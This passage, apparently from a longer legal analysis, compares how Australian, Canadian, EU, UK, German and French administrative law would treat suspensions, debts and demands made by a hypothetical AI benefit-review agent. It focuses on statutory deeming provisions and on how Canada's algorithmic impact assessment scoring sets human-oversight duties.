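The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The new articles don't define "decision" either. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance published on 31 March by the data protection regulator, the ICO, proposes a broad definition. It describes a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. As under Article 22, the special rules apply only if the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect, which makes it "significant", and is made without meaningful human involvement.

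The draft excludes software that only applies a rule a human has already set. For example, a shop chooses which payment cards to accept, and the card reader only applies that choice. The exclusion could have an odd effect on benefits, because a program that follows officials' orders to suspend everyone who hasn't replied within 14 days arguably makes no decision. An agent that weighs the file and chooses when to suspend does make one. On a literal reading, even Robodebt's income averaging might fall outside the definition, because people had written the rule in advance.

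The regulator probably doesn't intend that result. One of its examples of a significant decision is one made by a system that uses profiling to work out whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. But the draft gives no clear point at which a set of fixed rules becomes an evaluation of a person.

None of this is final. The consultation closed in May, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. That guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator also asked for evidence about AI agents by 20 November to inform the same code.

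### Canada's test for the whole system

Canada's directive avoids much of this difficulty because it covers any system that contributes to an administrative decision, even if the system makes only one decision in a series. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, the test is whether the software assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought. Software qualifies if it matches data from several sources for an officer, or if it estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent.

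Clerical work, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, does not count as a decision. Applying a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, or calculating a cost from published prices does not count either. But if even one step counts, the rules cover the whole system, so a department could not exempt the benefit-review agent on the grounds that most of its actions are clerical.

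Departments could still misapply the exclusion for calculations. Robodebt's averaging, for example, should fall within the directive because it replaced a judgment that staff used to make about whether there was enough evidence of a debt, but a department might have described it as simple arithmetic.

### The six steps under each test

The table applies these tests to the benefit-review agent. It assumes that officials approve none of the steps, that the agency has statutory powers to suspend payments and recover debts, and that no clause treats the agent's decisions as those of an official. The Canadian column shows whether a step would by itself bring the agent under the directive. "Probably" and "unclear" mark answers that depend on the wording of a statute or on an unsettled point.

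| Step | Australia: *Bond* | Australia: *Pintarich* | Canada: scope guide | EU: Article 22 | UK: draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the file and tax data | No. Gathering evidence is preparation. | No. Nobody has reached or expressed a conclusion. | Probably. The agent matches data to support a later decision. | No. Reading data settles nothing about the recipient. | No. The agent has not reached a conclusion. |
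| 2. Infers undeclared earnings | Probably not. It is a finding of fact, unless the statute requires that finding. | No. No official has reached the conclusion. | Yes. It is an assessment of the recipient. | Unclear. Later steps draw strongly on it, but the same agency takes them. | Unclear. It is a decision, but its effect comes later. |
| 3. Emails a request for payslips | Unclear. A demand under a statutory power may count, while an informal request is preparation. | Probably not. There is an outward act, but no official chose to send it. | Probably. It resembles opening an investigation. | Probably not. The AEPD treats sending emails as a separate kind of action. | Unclear. The agent chooses to ask, but the effect may be small. |
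| 4. Suspends the payment | Yes. It has an immediate effect under a statutory power. | Probably not. Officials set the permissions but did not consider this case. | Yes. It affects the recipient's interests and replaces judgment. | Probably. Losing income is a serious effect, even if temporary. | Probably. It resembles the draft's example of a frozen bank account. |
| 5. Records a debt | Probably. It asserts a liability, but under some statutes a debt arises without a decision. | Probably not. No official has adopted the figure. | Yes. The agent judges that there was an overpayment as well as calculating it. | Probably. It asserts that the recipient owes money. | Probably. It resembles determining a tax liability, which the draft lists. |
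| 6. Refers the debt for recovery | Unclear. It may only carry out step 5. | Probably not, unless an official considers the referral first. | Probably, if the agent chooses which debts to refer. | Unclear. The referral may add little to the effect of the debt. | Probably. The draft lists enforcement action as having legal effect. |

Apart from *Pintarich*, the tests mostly give the same result for the suspension. Their results differ most for the inference at step 2, which affects when the recipient should have a chance to respond. If the inference is itself a decision, the agency should tell her about the tax data before the agent concludes anything. If the suspension is the first decision, the email at step 3 could serve as her notice, as long as it reaches her and explains what the agency suspects and what will happen if she doesn't reply.

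### Harm without a decision

Suppose the agent confuses two people with similar names and emails one of them a demand for $4,000 that the other owes. The recipient borrows the money and pays. The agent has not changed her benefit or recorded a debt against her, so there may be no decision for her to challenge.

Australia's judicial review statute lists making a "demand" among its examples of decisions. But the demand must be made under an enactment, and Mason read nearly all the examples as exercises of a substantive power, so a message sent to the wrong person might not qualify. In *Pintarich*, Kerr gave the example of a tax demand from a dog catcher, which anyone can safely ignore, but a demand from the agency that pays your benefits is much harder to ignore.

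A similar problem arose in *Yorston v Attorney-General*, a 2026 New Zealand case. Ministry of Justice software had confused conviction dates with sentencing dates, so a man's record gave the wrong number of convictions. He argued that the errors had harmed him in later court proceedings and in job and tender applications. As Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* (2026) explains, the High Court held that producing the record was "essentially mechanical" and not open to judicial review. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that the ministry exercised executive power in producing such records. But the ministry had already corrected the errors, so the appeal no longer had a practical purpose and the court did not finally settle the point.

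The Court of Appeal's approach suits agents better, because it depends on who is using public power and doesn't require a decision. Privacy law can also help someone correct a false record, but it is less help to someone who has paid a false demand and wants the money back.

### Outcomes built from many small steps

An agent could also leave someone without income through steps that each look too minor to count as a decision. For example, it might move a claim to a slower queue because something in the file looks unusual. It asks for a document, can't read the scan and asks again, then marks the file as waiting for the claimant. Meanwhile the current payment period ends, and the payment system doesn't start a new one because the file is incomplete, so the claimant loses her income without receiving a refusal.

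Under *Bond*, most of these actions are procedural, and no one has made the final decision. In Australia, a person can go to court over an unreasonable delay in making a decision, and the court can order the agency to decide, but the order doesn't cover rent for the weeks already lost. The CJEU's concern about organisations getting around Article 22 would support treating the whole sequence as a decision, but a single score dominated the outcome in the SCHUFA case, and no single action does here. Canada's directive deals with the problem best, because its test already covers a series of contributing decisions.

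Human officials and older software can also let a claim lapse, but when an agent does so, the only evidence might be in the logs of the affected cases.

### Reviewing the whole process

A court that reviews the final decision can often examine the reasons for it and the process that led to it, as Mason pointed out in *Bond*, so it matters less whether the earlier steps count as decisions. If the agent suspended a payment, the recipient could argue that there was no evidence for the inference at step 2, and that she had no fair hearing because the email at step 3 went to an old address. The High Court's power to restrain federal officers under section 75(v) of the Constitution offers another route, because that section does not use the word "decision".

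This answer works well for the worked example if a court accepts that the suspension is a decision. It works less well for a claim that lapses, and even a successful challenge may come months after the money stopped. The answer also depends on whether the court sees evidence of what the software did.

The Canadian case *Mehrara* (2024) shows how that can go wrong. An officer used Chinook, a tool for processing immigration applications, in refusing a study permit. The applicants wanted the court record to include the working notes Chinook generated, its risk indicators and the underlying spreadsheet. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Justice Battista rejected this, essentially because the items were not relevant to the review the applicants had requested.

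The applicants still won, because the officer's reasons did not deal adequately with what they had submitted. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* adds that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application. In *Mehrara*, the court could compare an officer's written reasons with the applicants' evidence. If an agent suspends a payment by itself, there may be no such reasons. Its log could be the only record of how it got from the tax data to the suspension, so a court that left the log out would have very little to review.

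## Can a law hand an official's power to a machine?

A suspension can be a decision and still be invalid if nobody with the power to suspend made it. A benefits statute usually gives that power to a particular office-holder, such as the head of the department, who can often delegate it to other officials. Software isn't an official, so an ordinary delegation clause doesn't cover it.

Agencies need legal authority when software itself uses a power that a statute gives to an official. They don't need special permission to use software as a tool, because an official who works out a pension with a calculator still makes the decision. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, says agencies also don't need a statute to automate general office work, such as directing a minister's letters to the right team.

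Australian courts generally treat a decision that an agency had no power to make as having no legal effect. If the benefit-review agent suspended a payment without authority, the agency would have to restore it and decide again, even if the recipient had undeclared earnings. The same rule applies to favourable decisions, so someone could rely for years on a permit that was never valid. In Germany, an unlawful administrative act normally stands until an authority or a court sets it aside, which leaves the recipient to challenge it.

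### How a deeming provision works

Australia's parliament usually authorises automated decisions through a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer's decision as that of a named office-holder. It added one to social security law in 2001. By November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department had found 46 Acts that authorise automated decision-making (ADM) in some form.

One of the fuller examples is section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, which applies to the part of the Act on subsidised medicines. It works like this:

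1. The head of the health department, called the Secretary, arranges for computer programs to do things that the Act allows or requires the Secretary to do. The programs must be "under the Secretary's control".
2. When a program acts, "the responsible person for the arrangement is taken to have taken the administrative action". Here that person is the Secretary.
3. If the Secretary is satisfied that the program's decision is incorrect, the Secretary can replace it.

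The second step gives the program's action the legal authority it lacked, because the statute already allows the Secretary to act. Someone who disagrees with the action can challenge it as the Secretary's own, even if the Secretary has never heard of the case.

The clause treats the program's decision as the Secretary's, but that doesn't mean the decision was made properly. If the law requires the Secretary to weigh a person's circumstances and the program doesn't, the law treats the Secretary as having failed to weigh them. This is why a similar clause didn't make the 964 cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework lawful.

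The power to replace a decision is also easier to apply to a calculation than to a judgment. A payment of $400 is incorrect if the formula gives $500, but a refusal to extend a deadline may be harsh without being incorrect if the statute allowed either answer.

### What Australian drafters now require

Agencies that want a new clause instruct the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), last updated on 5 March, starts from the firm rule that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. OPC also counts software that recommends decisions, summarises files or matches data as automated decision-making (ADM), but doesn't apply the rule to those uses.

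The agency has to consult the Attorney-General's Department before it instructs OPC. The clause must set out which administrative actions the system may take and nominate, by position or title, a natural person who has ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or the head of the agency. (OPC also lists the agency itself as an option where it is a separate legal entity, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for a natural person.) OPC also expects the clause to include safeguards and transparency requirements, and it asks agencies to work out whether a person could seek merits review of a decision that an official has substituted for the computer's.

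OPC separates decisions that rest on objective criteria from those that need judgment. Its examples of the second kind include deciding whether someone has made reasonable efforts, whether a course of action is in the public interest and whether to begin an investigation. Agencies should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a clause that automates such decisions. Senate committees will examine whether the clause covers discretionary decisions and whether the system could apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual attention.

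On AI, OPC adds only that agencies will also have to consider ethical principles and mandatory guardrails. The note doesn't cover software that chooses its own steps. It is guidance for agencies, not a statement of official policy, so it can't stop parliament from passing a broader clause, and it can't invalidate the older ones.

### Would an existing clause cover an agent?

An AI agent is a computer program in the ordinary sense, and courts often apply old statutes to technology that parliament didn't foresee. An agency could therefore argue that an unamended clause from 2001 covers an AI agent in 2026.

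The control condition is harder to meet. With a fixed program, the Secretary controls every outcome by approving the rules. Officials who set up the benefit-review agent approve a goal and a list of permissions, and the agent chooses whether to write to the recipient again or suspend her payment. If an outside company supplies the language model, an update could change those choices without anyone at the agency deciding to change them.

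A court could accept permissions, logs and a way to stop the agent as enough control, since department heads control their staff no more closely than that. Or it could hold that the Secretary must know how the agent will use the power. The agency's position would be much stronger if the agent could suspend a payment only in circumstances that officials had defined.

The wording of the clause also matters. The Attorney-General's Department found that some clauses cover only specific decisions, while others extend to anything related to a decision, or to administrative actions in general. The clause in the *National Health Act 1953* is broad because its definition of administrative action includes doing "anything else related to making a decision". A clause like that would probably cover a formal demand for payslips at step 3, but one that mentions only decisions might not. The agent could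 then have authority to suspend a payment but not to demand the payslips first.

Many statutes also let an office-holder act only if "satisfied" of some fact. A clause that treats the program's decision as the Secretary's doesn't obviously treat the Secretary as satisfied of that fact, especially if the clause was written when the program only did arithmetic.

One agent might also need powers from several statutes. The benefit-review agent needs permission under tax law to read the tax data, authority under the benefits statute to suspend the payment, and perhaps authority under a third statute to recover the debt. A deeming provision in the benefits statute doesn't cover the powers in the other two. Section 101B doesn't even cover the rest of its own Act. It also splits control between two officials. The Secretary controls programs that use the minister's or the Secretary's powers, while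 the head of Medicare controls those that use the head of Medicare's powers. An agent that used powers from both groups would have to be under the control of both officials.

An agency can't list an agent's steps in advance, but it knows which tools it has given the agent. If lawyers match every tool to a power, and every power to a clause that allows automation, the agent can choose its own order of work and still act within the law. This check would fail if the agent had an open-ended tool, such as general access to edit any field in the payment system.

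### Germany's exclusion of discretion

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, has allowed fully automated administrative acts since 2017. Section 35a requires that another legal provision permit the automation and that the authority have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion (*Ermessen*) is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to suspend a payment. A margin of judgement (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is room to decide whether a case meets a standard, in areas where courts defer to the authority's expertise, and the usual example is marking exams.

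Under these conditions, software could calculate a fee from a fixed schedule if a law permitted it. It could not decide whether to suspend a payment under a provision that says the authority "may" do so, however well it performed in tests. A lawyer can tell from the statute whether a decision could be automated before the authority buys any software. However, section 35a applies only to acts issued entirely by machines, so an authority can avoid it by having an official approve each act.

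German benefits agencies mostly follow a different code, with a looser rule. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code allows a fully automated act unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. It doesn't expressly exclude discretionary decisions. The authority must consider facts a person has supplied if they matter to the case and the automated process would otherwise miss them. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021), a state parliament, included the same duty when it added section 35a to the state's general procedure law.

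The benefit-review agent might therefore be allowed to do more in a German benefits office than section 35a suggests. But a mismatch in the tax data followed by an unanswered email looks very much like a reason for an official to handle the case.

The German government's October 2025 modernisation agenda included a legal basis for fully automated acts, which was one reason the industry association Bitkom welcomed it. But the changes to the Administrative Procedure Act in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), a committee report from May, leave section 35a as it is. In Austria, a 2026 draft law on the website of the Parlament Österreich would introduce fully automated written decisions.

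### France's limit on algorithms that change their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament widened the power of public bodies to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the constitutional court. They argued, among other things, that an authority using a self-learning algorithm would not know the rules behind its own decisions.

In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law but read it narrowly. Under the decision, an authority can rely on an algorithm alone to assess a person only if it has set the rules and criteria in advance. It must also control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail how the algorithm handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore can't be the sole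 basis for an individual decision. An authority may still use a system that learns if officials check and approve each revision before it takes effect.

A language model doesn't necessarily break this rule, because its internal settings normally stay the same from one case to the next. But some agents have a long-term memory. Suppose the benefit-review agent finds that recipients with old email addresses rarely reply, and stores a note to allow them less time. That note works as a new rule, and the authority would have to approve it before the agent could use it.

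An agent with no memory could still fail the French test, because the authority must set the criteria in advance. "Find and correct overpayments" sets a goal but gives no criteria for choosing between a second letter and a suspension. Officials could write such criteria into the agent's instructions, but they would also have to show that the agent followed them.

### Can a machine exercise discretion?

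The German exclusion and the Australian caution both reflect a worry that software will fetter an official's discretion by applying a fixed rule to every case. But the law does allow some rules. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a British ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords held that the ministry could have such a policy, even one precise enough to call a rule, provided it would still listen to anyone with something new to say.

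Conventional software can't meet that condition by itself. Suppose a program suspends every recipient who misses a deadline, and one missed hers because she was in hospital with her son. She can write to explain, but her letter won't affect the program's decision unless a programmer has already provided for hospital stays.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, repeats 2004 advice from the Administrative Review Council, a government advisory body, that systems which make decisions are generally suitable only where no discretion is involved. The Ombudsman notes that courts have not clearly settled whether a person, rather than a machine, must exercise every discretion, and tells agencies to avoid automating discretions until they have independent external legal advice. Automation is also unsuitable if it would make decisions less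 accurate or seriously damage public confidence. A decision that could significantly harm someone needs a ready plan for correcting errors and more scrutiny than one with a brief, easily reversible effect.

The Ombudsman is more positive about software that supports an official's judgment. Such software can, for example, list the factors to consider and require the official to record reasons. An agent could support the official well by finding the hospital letter and showing it to them.

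Large language models weaken the argument that automation fetters discretion. A model can read a hospital letter, connect it to a missed deadline and recommend more time, even if no programmer foresaw the situation. The Attorney-General's Department accepts that AI may let automated systems consider more factors and more complicated facts than rules-based systems can. It also warns of bias and of results that even the programmers may be unable to explain.

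Coglianese and Lai (2022) make a broader case for automation in *Assessing Automated Administration*. They argue that agencies should compare AI with the human decisions it would replace, which suffer from fatigue, bias and inconsistency. One of their examples is disability benefits in the United States. A 2011 study by the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse found that, among the 15 most active judges in one Social Security office, some granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. The choice of judge could therefore matter more to a claimant than the facts. Coglianese and Lai also argue that an agency can correct one shared system more easily than it can retrain a large staff.

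Their best figures are for prediction tasks. They cite research suggesting that machine learning could cut the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime, and could help inspectors find up to 600% more water pollution violations. Researchers can check these predictions against what happened later, but no later event shows whether an agency should have waived a $4,000 debt because of hardship. The closest check is to have experienced reviewers decide the same cases without seeing the agent's answers, which measures how often the agent agrees with people who may be inconsistent themselves.

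Coglianese and Lai find no intrinsic barrier to automated decisions in US law. American courts require Congress to give an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power. Coglianese and Lai think an algorithm would easily meet this test, because machine learning works only if someone states its goal with mathematical precision. That is true of a model that predicts pollution violations, but the benefit-review agent's goal is a phrase in ordinary English that leaves open how much hardship should count against a suspension. In this respect, the agent is more like an official applying a vague statute than the algorithms they had in mind.

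An agent can also fetter a discretion in ways that are harder to detect than a rule written in code. If its instructions are to suspend after 14 days without exception, the agency has adopted a fixed rule in English. If the instructions omit hardship, the model may still consistently give it little weight. That tendency would influence every case the agent handled, even though nobody had adopted it as policy, whereas a severe official affects only their own cases. The model might also respond to legally irrelevant factors, such as how fluently someone writes. Officials do this too, but an agency can ask an official about a decision and check the answer against the official's other work.

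When a parliament gives a discretion to the head of a department, it chooses both who weighs the case and who must answer for the result. Even an agent that weighed hardship perfectly would therefore need a statute authorising it to decide. A parliament could reasonably begin by authorising agents to use discretion in a person's favour, for example to extend a deadline or accept a late document, and leave suspensions to officials. The recipient with a son in hospital would get her extra time at once, and a mistaken extension would usually delay the agency by a few weeks.

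## What does Canada's directive require of an agent?

Canada's directive regulates how a department prepares, runs and reports on an automated decision system, with heavier duties for systems whose effects are likely to be more serious. A department that wanted to use the benefit-review agent would start by working out how serious its effects could be. The directive doesn't give software the legal power to decide, so the department must find that power in its own statute. Under the directive, it must consult its lawyers while the project is still a concept.

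### The algorithmic impact assessment

The department would do this with the algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), an online questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page (updated May 2026), it has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or how the department manages the risk. The risk questions cover six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Examples of what the questions cover |
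|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged clients, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | How easy it is to explain, whether it learns in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision, such as social assistance or licensing |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last |
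| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, sources, security classification |

These add up to a maximum raw impact score of 169. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, of which 10 are for consultation and the rest for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The scores combine like this:

1. If the department earns less than 80% of the mitigation points, its current score is the same as its raw score.
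2. If it earns 80% or more, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score.
3. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

Strong mitigation can lower a system by one level but not two. For example, a raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which is Level III. The deduction for mitigation lowers it to about 81, or 48%, which is Level II. This removes the Level III requirement that a human make the final decision. Some mitigation, such as testing data for bias, makes mistakes less likely. But a department also earns points for consulting people and keeping good records, which don't reduce the harm a wrongly stopped payment causes.

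The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about. For risk questions, though, it can understate the risk, because an agent that nobody has studied closely could score lower than one with known problems. A few questions, including one about bias in the training data, allow "unsure" as an answer.

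The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. It publishes the final version on the government's open data site.

### The duties at each level

The table shows four duties that vary by level, as they stood in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
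|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever the department offers the service | The same, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | Human intervention points during the process, and a human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on design and functions | Documentation and completed courses | Recurring courses, with a way to verify completion |
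| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

Peer review also becomes stricter, from none at Level I to at least one outside expert at Level II and at least two at Level IV. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. It needs to give only a general explanation of common results at the lowest level, but at the higher levels it must give anyone refused a benefit an explanation with the decision.

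Other duties apply at every level. The department must test for bias, monitor results, tell people how they can challenge a decision and publish information on how well the system works. The 2023 text also requires suppliers to deliver all released versions of their proprietary software components to the department, which must keep them safe. This would be awkward for many agents, because companies that sell access to a large language model over the internet don't normally hand over the model itself. A department could meet the requirement more easily with a model that anyone can download.

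The directive has changed since 2023, but according to the current page on the impact assessment, peer review and human involvement still increase with the impact level. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites sources as recent as November, also describes the rule on final decisions by humans as current. It suggests that the directive may extend to agents that delegate work or carry out transactions. However, it relies on the 2023 text, so it is weak evidence about the revised version.

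### The 2025 revision

That revision came out of the directive's fourth review, which began in summer 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) before publication. Before launch, the same official would send the secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive, and the secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries.

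The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets the old wording beside the proposed wording. Departments would have to:

- test systems for accuracy and for possible breaches of human rights, as well as for bias
- record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where a human overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems
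- make sure that ways to challenge a decision are timely, effective and easy to use
- train everyone who develops, uses or manages a system, or makes decisions with it.

The draft also dropped a duty to release the government's own source code, because other federal software no longer has to meet it.

The record of overrides would be especially useful for an agent. If officials kept reversing its suspensions of students' benefits, the record could show a pattern that nobody had noticed in individual files.

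The secretariat published the revised directive in the summer of 2025, as IAB Canada, a trade association for online advertising, noted at the time in its *Policy Summer Reading List*. IAB Canada also listed monitoring for bias and human rights among the main elements of the new version. The final text differs from the draft. For example, the duty to consult lawyers was subsection 6.3.10 in the draft, but the current page on the AIA refers to it as 6.3.12. The page confirms that departments must approve their assessments as well as review and update them. It also refers to a second reporting duty under the number that the draft gave to the compliance summary.

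Systems that already existed had an extra year to comply. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* and *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American AI risk framework for Canada, both give 24 June 2026 as the deadline for systems that departments developed or bought before 24 June 2025. Neither source is official, and *SCITUS* says the directive covers about 400 institutions when the government's own figure is about 97, but their agreement gives the date some support. That deadline has now passed, and a department that began building an agent today would not get the extra year.

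### Scoring the benefit-review agent

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions but not the points for each answer, so the score below is an estimate. Each area gets a quarter of its maximum points if most of the answers suggest low risk, half if they are mixed, and three-quarters if most suggest high risk, rounded to whole points.

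The estimate assumes that the department uses a commercial language model that doesn't learn from one case to the next, and that no official approves individual steps. Many of its clients have low incomes, and the programme is already under public scrutiny. A wrong suspension or debt could have a high impact on someone's finances and well-being, and the effects could last for months.

The first column of scores treats all six steps as one system. The other two columns treat the agent as two systems, one that investigates (steps 1 to 3) and one that suspends payments and raises debts (steps 4 to 6).

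| Area | Maximum | Whole workflow | Steps 1 to 3 | Steps 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| System | 17 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 39 | 13 | 39 |
| Data | 55 | 28 | 28 | 14 |
| **Raw score** | **169** | **106 (63%)** | **80 (47%)** | **92 (54%)** |
| **Level without the deduction** | | **III** | **II** | **III** |
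| **Score with the deduction** | | **90 (53%)** | **68 (40%)** | **78 (46%)** |
| **Level with the deduction** | | **III** | **II** | **II** |

Steps 1 to 3 score low on impact because reading a file and asking for payslips don't change anyone's payment. Steps 4 to 6 score lower on data because they use the first system's finding and the department's own payment records, and don't need the tax feed.

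Suppose the department has done enough mitigation to earn the deduction. If it assesses the whole workflow, the agent is at Level III and a human must make the final decision. If it assesses the two parts separately, both are at Level II and the directive doesn't require human involvement in either, even though the software and its effect on the recipient are the same.

Small changes in the assumptions can change this result. If the whole workflow had a raw score of 99 instead of 106, the deduction would bring it to Level II as well. One or two milder answers about impact could therefore remove the human decision-maker even if the workflow were not split.

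The better reading of the rules is that a department should assess the whole workflow. The directive covers systems that make one decision in a series, and the questionnaire asks about the "administrative decision(s)" that an algorithm supports, so one assessment can cover several decisions. But the 2023 definition of an automated decision system, "any technology" that assists or replaces human judgment, doesn't settle when several connected tools count as one system. If different teams or suppliers built the parts, a department might assess them separately in good faith.

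Software that works early in a process can get a very low impact score, even in a benefits programme. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload shows a raw score of 30 on an older version of the questionnaire, which places the system at Level I. That level requires no notice and no peer review. The score may well be right, since officers recalculate a claim when a client asks about it. But a department could describe an agent's first steps in much the same way, and the agent might then get a similarly low score.

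The questionnaire also misses the most distinctive feature of an agent, which is its ability to act on other systems. One question is whether a system will "interface with other IT systems", and the answer is yes both for software that can only read payment records and for software that can stop payments. The questions on impact should reveal the difference, but only if the person answering has considered every tool the agent can use. Another question is whether the model is "generative", and the examples given are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, statistical methods much older than language models.

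### A human decision that comes too late

At Level III, the 2023 text requires "specific human intervention points during the decision-making process" and a final decision made by a human. It doesn't specify where those points should be.

The suspension at step 4 is an administrative decision in its own right, so a human should have the final say on it as well as on the debt at step 5. On this reading, an official would have to decide the two steps separately, and the agent could only prepare them. A department would find it hard to justify treating the suspension as a temporary measure and the debt as the final decision. An official would then review the case before the agent recorded a debt, but after the recipient had already gone without her payment.

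The recipient can't normally sue on the directive alone, so she has little power to insist on that reading. The department's interpretation would probably stand unless the Treasury Board or its secretariat objected.

The assessment could also understate the harm. It has one question about whether the decision's impacts are reversible and one about how long they could last. A department thinking about the payment could answer that the impacts are reversible, because it can repay the money. If it thought about the recipient's rent, it might answer that they are difficult to reverse, because repayment doesn't necessarily get someone their home back. Since an agent takes several actions, the department also has to choose which of them it is answering for.

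Some of the mitigation questions suggest a solution. They cover whether the audit trail identifies all the "key decision points" and whether the department has linked each one to the relevant law or policy. A department that did this before launch would have to recognise the suspension as a decision point, and could then make the software wait there for an official. But the answers only count towards a score, and a department can answer no and still launch.

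### New tools and new models

A department must update its Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) when a system's functionality or scope changes. For conventional software, this might happen every few years, when the department adds a major feature. An agent can change much more often, because adding a tool may take an afternoon and suppliers regularly replace the language models they sell.

Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, a system needs a new assessment if it gains better analytical capabilities, serves a different group of clients or is used in a related service. Security patches and routine maintenance don't require one, and neither does retraining a model if its capabilities stay much the same. The department may also have to update its legal advice, privacy assessment and security assessment after a significant change.

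Letting an agent suspend payments would clearly be a significant change if it could previously only read files. A new version of the language model is harder to classify. The supplier might describe it as an improvement in reasoning, which sounds like an analytical upgrade, but the department might see no difference in its tests. The tests could also miss a difference. If the new model were slightly more likely to infer undeclared earnings, the agent could suspend more payments even though its tools and instructions were the same.

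Reassessment takes effort, so departments have a reason to classify a change as maintenance. The secretariat recommends a team from several disciplines for each assessment, and a Level III system also needs peer review and the deputy head's approval. A department could reduce this work by freezing the model version and running the same test cases before each change. It would then do a full reassessment whenever the agent gained a tool that could affect a client or the test results moved by more than an agreed amount. The directive doesn't prescribe this method, but it would fit the existing duty to monitor results.

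The rules do cover some kinds of gradual change. In the questionnaire, departments state whether an algorithm will "continue to learn and evolve as it is used" and, if so, whether they monitor the changes. For an agent with a long-term memory, a department should answer yes to the first question. The secretariat also suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV and for those whose environment changes rapidly.

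### What the directive leaves out

The directive doesn't apply to research systems whose results never contribute to decisions about real clients. It does cover a pilot that affects even a few people, so it would apply if a department let the benefit-review agent suspend 50 payments as an experiment. The department could run the agent on copies of old files for months without an AIA, although privacy and security rules would still apply. This exclusion is sensible because such testing could find errors before they affected anyone.

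The directive also excludes clerical tasks, and one of the government's examples is sending an automatic email based on set keywords. A department might therefore be more tempted to split an agent into parts, treat step 3 as a separate mailing tool, and conclude that this tool needs no assessment. But the email is part of the investigation, because the agent chooses whom to write to and when.

The directive's uneven coverage of institutions is harder to justify from a benefit recipient's point of view. The directive doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency, for example, so the agency could use an AI agent to match income records without completing an algorithmic impact assessment. If the benefits department then used the results, its own assessment would have to cover the accuracy of that data. The directive also doesn't cover the Canadian Armed Forces or provincial and municipal governments,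 and the provinces run most of Canada's welfare programmes.

The 2023 text also excluded the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other officers who report to Parliament, but the fourth review proposed removing that exclusion. Other federal bodies can voluntarily adopt the directive's requirements by signing an agreement with the secretariat. The government encourages, but does not require, departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can for national security systems.

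### Do departments comply?

Compliance is hard to measure because a count of published assessments means little without a list of the systems that should have one. Canada's public register of federal AI systems can't simply serve as that list. It may include systems the directive doesn't cover, such as AI that summarises news articles, and omit some that it does, such as decision systems that follow fixed rules and involve no AI.

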